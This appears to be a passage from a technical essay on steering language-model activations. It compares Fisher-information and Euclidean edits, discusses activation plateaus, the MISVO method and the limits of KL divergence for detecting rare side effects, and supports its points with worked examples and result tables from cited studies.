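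The formula overestimates the disruption from the norm-minimal edit, which soon gives the first token nearly all the probability, so that further steps change little. It underestimates the disruption from the Fisher edit by a factor of nearly seven. Moving along the second axis caused little disruption at first only because the third token was improbable. As that token becomes likely, the axis's disruption factor rises from 0.0099 to 0.24.

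The Fisher edit's advantage therefore shrinks as the target score change grows. It is about 10 times for a change of 2, 6 times for 3 and 2.2 times for 5. Even the best possible edit has an advantage of only 2.8 times for a change of 5.

The direction of the Fisher edit is more reliable than the prediction of how much the edit will disrupt the model. At a change of 5, the actual disruption is 29% above the minimum, even though the prediction was off by a factor of seven. Wang and colleagues say more generally that the solved direction stays accurate for larger changes than the formula for disruption does.

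Recomputing the metric during the edit removes most of the remaining error. The edit in the table's third row recomputes it each time the score rises by 1. At the final activation, the result approaches the exact minimum as the steps get smaller, because they follow the path in Park and colleagues' theorem. Earlier layers have no such guarantee, because taking the least disruptive step from each current activation may not lead to the least disruptive endpoint.

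### Large edits in real models

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* tests how fast the advantage shrinks as edits get larger. It covers 11 models and scores such as a preference for true statements. The paper predicts from G how much more off-target divergence a Euclidean edit will cause than a damped Fisher edit with the same effect on the score. The advantage was roughly as large as predicted, with a median ratio of measured to predicted advantage of 0.967 over more than 3,500 measurements. But it fell further short of the prediction as edits grew. The average ratio was 0.918 at the smallest of three edit sizes, 0.860 at the next, and 0.755 at the largest.

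The same paper also recomputed both kinds of edit after every step. For the same change in score, the Fisher paths accumulated about 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than the Euclidean ones. The accumulated divergence is the sum of the divergences between successive predictions, not the divergence between the first and last. Cutting a path into twice as many small steps roughly halves this sum without changing the path's start or end.

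In the three-token example, the divergences of the individual steps add up to 0.19 nats for the recomputed path and 0.26 nats for the norm-minimal edit taken in five equal steps. The ratio of these sums is 1.4, while the ratio of the divergences from start to end is 2.7. The sums therefore understate the recomputed path's advantage here, and could overstate it elsewhere. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* uses path length instead, which adds up lengths rather than squared lengths and so doesn't depend on the number of steps. But path length still includes the intermediate changes, and a user sees only the final result.

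### Activation plateaus

A transformer's sensitivity to edits can change abruptly, whereas the three-token model's changes smoothly. In the interim research report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations near the bottom of GPT-2 Small in random directions with realistic covariance. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then rose. They call the flat part an activation plateau. When they started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the mean and covariance of real ones, the divergence rose immediately.

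In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the last token's activation in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very", the model's final activation stayed nearly constant, jumped somewhere in the middle, then stayed nearly constant again. For two prompts that differed only in having "dust" or "mist", it changed at an even rate.

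The jumps became sharper in larger models and with more training, and untrained models showed almost none. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but named Gemma as an exception. Later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may not apply to all Gemma models.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the plateaus to the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 Large. Holding the outputs of those blocks constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant hardly changed them. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more, so the boundaries were sharper for edits made earlier in the model.

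As a toy example, suppose each layer turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 3x² − 2x³. Four such layers turn 0.3 into 0.005 and 0.7 into 0.995, and they stretch small differences around 0.5 about fivefold. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so a metric computed there would assign zero effect to every edit, even one that moves x to 1 and changes the output from 0 to 1.

Real plateaus aren't perfectly flat, but the problem is the same. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the Jacobians of the feedforward blocks rise steeply at the boundary, so a G computed well inside a plateau contains little information about where the plateau ends. This may be why the errors of end-to-end autoencoders, described earlier, were harmless up to a certain length and then suddenly became disruptive.

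Steering often can't avoid the plateau's boundary, because an edit that stays on the plateau changes the prediction little. Recomputing G in short steps should at least detect the steep region once the edit reaches it. But the Jacobian may change so fast near a boundary that its value at one point is a poor guide to the next step. This could explain why Wang and colleagues got worse results in their larger models when they recomputed the Jacobian at every step, though nobody has tested this explanation.

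An edited activation may also be less protected against further edits than the original. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations from the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder and found that they lacked the plateaus of real ones. If steered activations resemble these artificial ones, a second edit at a later layer could do more damage than it would alone.

### When mixed edits cost less than a quadratic formula allows

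Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked at the shape of the plateau's edge. They took two perpendicular directions, such as one for wealth and one for gender, and rotated activations at an early layer towards each direction and towards mixtures of the two. For each mixture, they recorded how far they could go before the activation near the top of the model had changed by a set amount. If a and b are the edit's parts along the two directions, and a₀ and b₀ are the sizes at which each direction alone reaches the edge, they describe the edge by

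(a/a₀)^p + (b/b₀)^p = 1.

The edge is an ellipse when p = 2 and bulges outward when p is larger. If each direction is scaled to reach the edge at length 1 on its own, an equal mixture of two directions reaches it at length 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1 for p = 2 and about 1.05 for p = 2.3. If each direction had a separate threshold, p would be infinite, and the mixture could be 41% longer than either direction alone before reaching the edge.

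The table gives the median exponents in Gemma-2-9B.

| Directions | Median p |
|---|---|
| Differences of means for concepts | 2.30 |
| Dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Directions found by searching for large downstream effects | 2.16 |
| Averaged differences between unrelated activations | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.02 |
| Directions of highest variance | 1.97 |

The result for concepts held in five other models, at other layers, and with KL divergence in the output as the measure instead. Gradually turning the concept directions towards random ones lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2. The control with unrelated activations is the most convincing, because those directions have the same covariance as concept directions and differ only in lacking the concept.

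An exponent above 2 counts against any quadratic measure, whether it comes from Euclidean length, Fisher information or a covariance matrix. Any such measure gives an edit of size a along one direction and b along the other the value Aa² + Bb² + 2Cab. If C is zero, the edge is an ellipse with p = 2. If C is negative, mixtures of the two directions reach the edge later, which looks like a higher exponent, but reversing one direction makes them reach it sooner. Over many pairs with arbitrary signs, the exponent should therefore average out near 2, as it does for the controls.

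The experiments mix each pair with only one choice of signs, so they don't rule out a systematic negative C for concept directions. That seems unlikely, since the negative C would have to recur in 318 pairs and six models. Reversing one direction in each pair would show whether it exists.

This is consistent with the derivation of G because the derivation holds for small enough edits, while the exponent describes the edge of the plateau, where edits are large enough to matter.

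It also suggests that spreading an edit over several concept directions can be safer than putting it all in one. The effect is modest at p = 2.3. If the formula extends beyond pairs, an edit spread equally over ten directions could be about 16% longer before it reaches the edge. The best mixture also changes only slightly. If two equally sensitive directions both raise a score, one twice as fast as the other, the best edit puts 67% of the total in the faster direction under a quadratic penalty and 63% with p = 2.3.

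The true effect may be stronger than measured, because concept vectors in language models are probably imperfectly aligned with the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the features themselves, but between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the pattern as error correction, in which the model suppresses small amounts of noise spread over many features but responds when one feature changes clearly. They acknowledge that the plateaus could have another cause.

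### Costs over a whole response

A response of 500 tokens depends on 500 predictions. Entesari and colleagues address this with a method called MISVO. It adds a separate vector u(t) to the final activation at each position t of the response, just before the unembedding. It then adjusts these vectors by trial and error to raise a reward, such as the score from a model that predicts human preferences, while penalizing

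½ Σ u(t)ᵀH̄(t)u(t).

Here H̄(t) is the output Fisher matrix at position t, averaged over responses that the unedited model wrote.

The quantity they would ideally penalize is the KL divergence between whole responses. It equals the sum of the next-token divergences at every position, averaged over texts that the edited model writes. Its gradient with respect to u(t) has two parts:

- The direct term describes how u(t) changes the prediction at position t. It equals the Fisher matrix at the edited activation times u(t), averaged over texts.
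- The later-token term describes how u(t) changes which text comes next, and so how much divergence the later edits cause. If u(t) makes "However" more likely, and the later edits have a large effect after "However", then u(t) is partly responsible for that effect.

MISVO's penalty omits the later-token term. This is justified for small edits because the term is proportional to the divergences at later positions, which are quadratic in the size of the later edits. The direct term shrinks more slowly, in proportion to u(t).

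Entesari and colleagues also prove how large the total error can be. If B is the most that the unembedding matrix can lengthen a vector, V is the size of the vocabulary and all edits have length r, the error at position t of T is at most

B³r² · (3 + √V·(t − 1) + (T − t)).

This bound is very loose. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, halfway through a 512-token response, it is about 91,000·B³r². The term that MISVO uses is at most B²r, so the bound guarantees nothing unless Br is below about 0.00001, where an edit barely changes any logit. The theorem shows that the next-token and whole-response measures agree for small enough edits, but not that useful edits are that small.

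### What the MISVO experiments compare

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They compared it with AISP, an earlier method that edits the same activations using random perturbations, and with picking the best of the same number of responses sampled from the unedited model. MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven settings, including one tie. Its responses were about as repetitive and as relevant to the prompt as those from ordinary sampling.

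The most relevant comparison replaces the Fisher penalty with other penalties, on 100 prompts with the smallest model. It measures divergences on text that the unedited model wrote and sums them over each whole response.

| Method | Best reward found | Length of all edits together | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
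| Direct estimate of whole-response KL | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 ordinary samples | 8.89 | – | – |

This table can't show whether the Fisher penalty is better than the Euclidean one, because it includes each penalty at only one strength. At that strength, the Euclidean penalty was so restrictive that the edits hardly changed the model. Their divergence was about 50 times lower than MISVO's, and their reward was below that of ordinary sampling. With a weaker Euclidean penalty, the reward might have reached 9.60 at a divergence above or below 47.5 nats.

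Dividing the divergence by the squared length of the edit gives about 0.0004 nats for both penalties, so this rough calculation gives no sign that MISVO found directions that cause less divergence for the same length. This is only a hint, because the quadratic formula isn't reliable for edits this large and a fair comparison would also take the reward into account.

Fisher information does explain why AISP's edits in the table produced only 6.4 times the divergence of MISVO's, despite being almost eight times as long. For the same mix of directions, the formula would predict about 60 times the divergence. But AISP relies on random perturbations, which the experiments with isotropic noise showed to be unusually harmless for their length. The divergence also can't keep growing quadratically once the likely tokens have changed.

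The direct estimate of the whole-response KL did worse than the Fisher penalty on both reward and divergence, which is odd because the Fisher penalty approximates that KL. Entesari and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they note that sampling-based estimates of the later-token term can be very noisy, so a cruder penalty with a stable gradient may be easier to optimize.

### Effects that arrive later

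MISVO edits activations after the last attention block, so its edits can affect later predictions only through the tokens the model generates. An edit in the middle of the model can also affect later predictions through attention, even if the next token stays the same, because later positions can attend to the edited activation.

The Fisher cost extends to this case. Let G(t) be the pullback metric from the edited activation to the prediction of the t-th token after it. For a small edit, the whole-response KL is approximately

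½δᵀ(G(1) + G(2) + …)δ,

with each matrix averaged over texts that the unedited model writes. The edit also changes which texts the model writes, but that affects only terms of third order, for the same reason as in MISVO. An edit that leaves the next token alone and changes the fifth then has a cost above zero. FishBack uses only G(1), so it can't penalize such an edit.

Guda provides some evidence that delayed effects are common. In ten instruction-tuned models, Guda removed the component of each activation along the predicted token's unembedding vector, then ranked the remaining directions by how much the activations varied along them between prompts. At about 70% of the model's depth, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one group of these directions at every generated token. The next table counts the first generated token as 0 and leaves out responses that never changed.

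| Directions scrambled | Text changed at token 0 | Average first changed token | Different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 most variable | 64.0% | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| Next 16 | 28.2% | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| Next 33 to 51 | 23.1% | 6.52 | 6.5% |

Scrambling the first group often changed the kind of response, such as from continuing the text to commenting on it. Scrambling the other groups mostly preserved the kind of response but changed the content several tokens later.

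A test that checked only whether the next word changed would have missed most of the effect of the second and third groups. A next-token KL might have detected it, because the models always wrote their most probable token, and a scramble could have changed the probabilities from the start without changing the text. Guda also repeated the rotation at every token, so it had a new chance to change the text each time. If it had changed each token with an independent probability of 28.2%, the text would have stayed the same for about 2.5 tokens on average. The observed 5.63 tokens is longer, but differences between prompts could explain this.

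Testing an edit only once can make a direction look safe even if it does considerable damage when the edit stays on throughout a response. When Guda rotated the first group only once, at an early layer, its direction turned by about 102 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, it was back to within two degrees of normal in the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design (which routes each token through only part of the network).

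### Cheap changes that matter

KL divergence measures changes in probability, regardless of what the words mean. Suppose a model begins its answers with "Yes" or "Sure", each half the time, and an edit changes this to 95% and 5%. The KL divergence is 0.83 nats, even though the answers mean the same thing. If another edit raises the probability of a harmful action from 0.01% to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.0095 nats.

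If someone could list the outputs that share a meaning, merging them before computing the divergence would fix the first problem but not the second. Other measures based on the probability of text can fail in similar ways. For example, the rotations in Pythia-410M raised the loss more than rescaling did but harmed grammar less.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, shows how much a small divergence allows. If p and q are the distributions before and after the edit, the probability of any event E satisfies

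|q(E) − p(E)| ≤ √(KL/2).

With a KL of 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is √0.01 = 0.1. An edit with such a small KL can therefore move an event's probability by up to ten percentage points. The bound is nearly exact for events that start at 50%. A rare event's probability can't rise by as many percentage points, but it can become many times larger. The next table gives the highest probability an event can reach at this KL, for both orders of the two distributions.

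| Starting probability | KL(original‖edited) = 0.02 | KL(edited‖original) = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 1% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.63% |
| 0.0001% | 2.0% | 0.29% |

In the last row, a one-in-a-million event can become up to 20,000 times as likely under the first order and up to about 2,900 times as likely under the second. A typical edit will change rare events far less, but a low divergence can't rule out changes this large.

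The inequality also becomes useless over long responses. If every token contributes 0.02 nats, a 500-token response has a KL of 10 nats, and the bound on the change in probability is 2.2, even though a probability can't change by more than 1.

Minimizing the Fisher estimate of KL can make this worse, because the estimate for raising an improbable token's logit is proportional to that token's probability. For the harmful action above, the quadratic formula gives only 0.0011 nats, about a ninth of the actual KL. If raising that token's logit also helps reach the target, the Fisher edit will use that direction heavily. The norm-minimal edit doesn't protect against this either, but it doesn't particularly favor directions that affect rare tokens.

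When the harmful action is known in advance, one can add a second constraint that holds its log-probability fixed and solve for the least disruptive edit that meets both constraints. There is no comparable method for rare behaviors that nobody has thought of. The existing tests would probably not detect these behaviors either, because Wang and colleagues measure off-target KL on likely tokens, and Entesari and colleagues measure reward, repetition, relevance and KL.

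### The order of the distributions and the choice of prompts

Wang and colleagues measure KL(original‖edited), while Entesari and colleagues penalize KL(edited‖original). The order matters for large edits. KL(original‖edited) is large when the edit nearly eliminates likely outputs, so it is the better measure for detecting lost abilities. KL(edited‖original) is large when the edited model often produces outputs that the original almost never produced, so it is the better measure for detecting new harmful behavior. Reporting both takes almost no extra computation, because they use the same two sets of probabilities.

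Both divergences also depend on which prompts are used. If an edit causes a change of 2 nats on one prompt in a thousand and none elsewhere, the average is 0.002 nats. A bank of a few hundred neutral prompts will probably contain none of the affected kind.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* shows how much the choice of prompts can affect the edit itself. In four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, it computed one reusable edit from four prompts on which the behavior was supposed to change, then measured the side effects on continuations of four other prompts, the reference prompts. An edit based on G averaged over the reference prompts caused about a sixth to a third as much KL on those continuations as a Euclidean edit with the same intended effect, and at most half as much as an edit based on G from the first four prompts alone.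 The edits also worked on new prompts, shifting the average score in the intended direction in all 24 settings.

This matched comparison over several tokens, which the MISVO experiments lack, favors the Fisher edit. But it measures side effects on the same four reference prompts used to build the metric, which gives the edit an advantage. Measuring side effects on a third set of prompts would show how much of the reduction carries over to other text.
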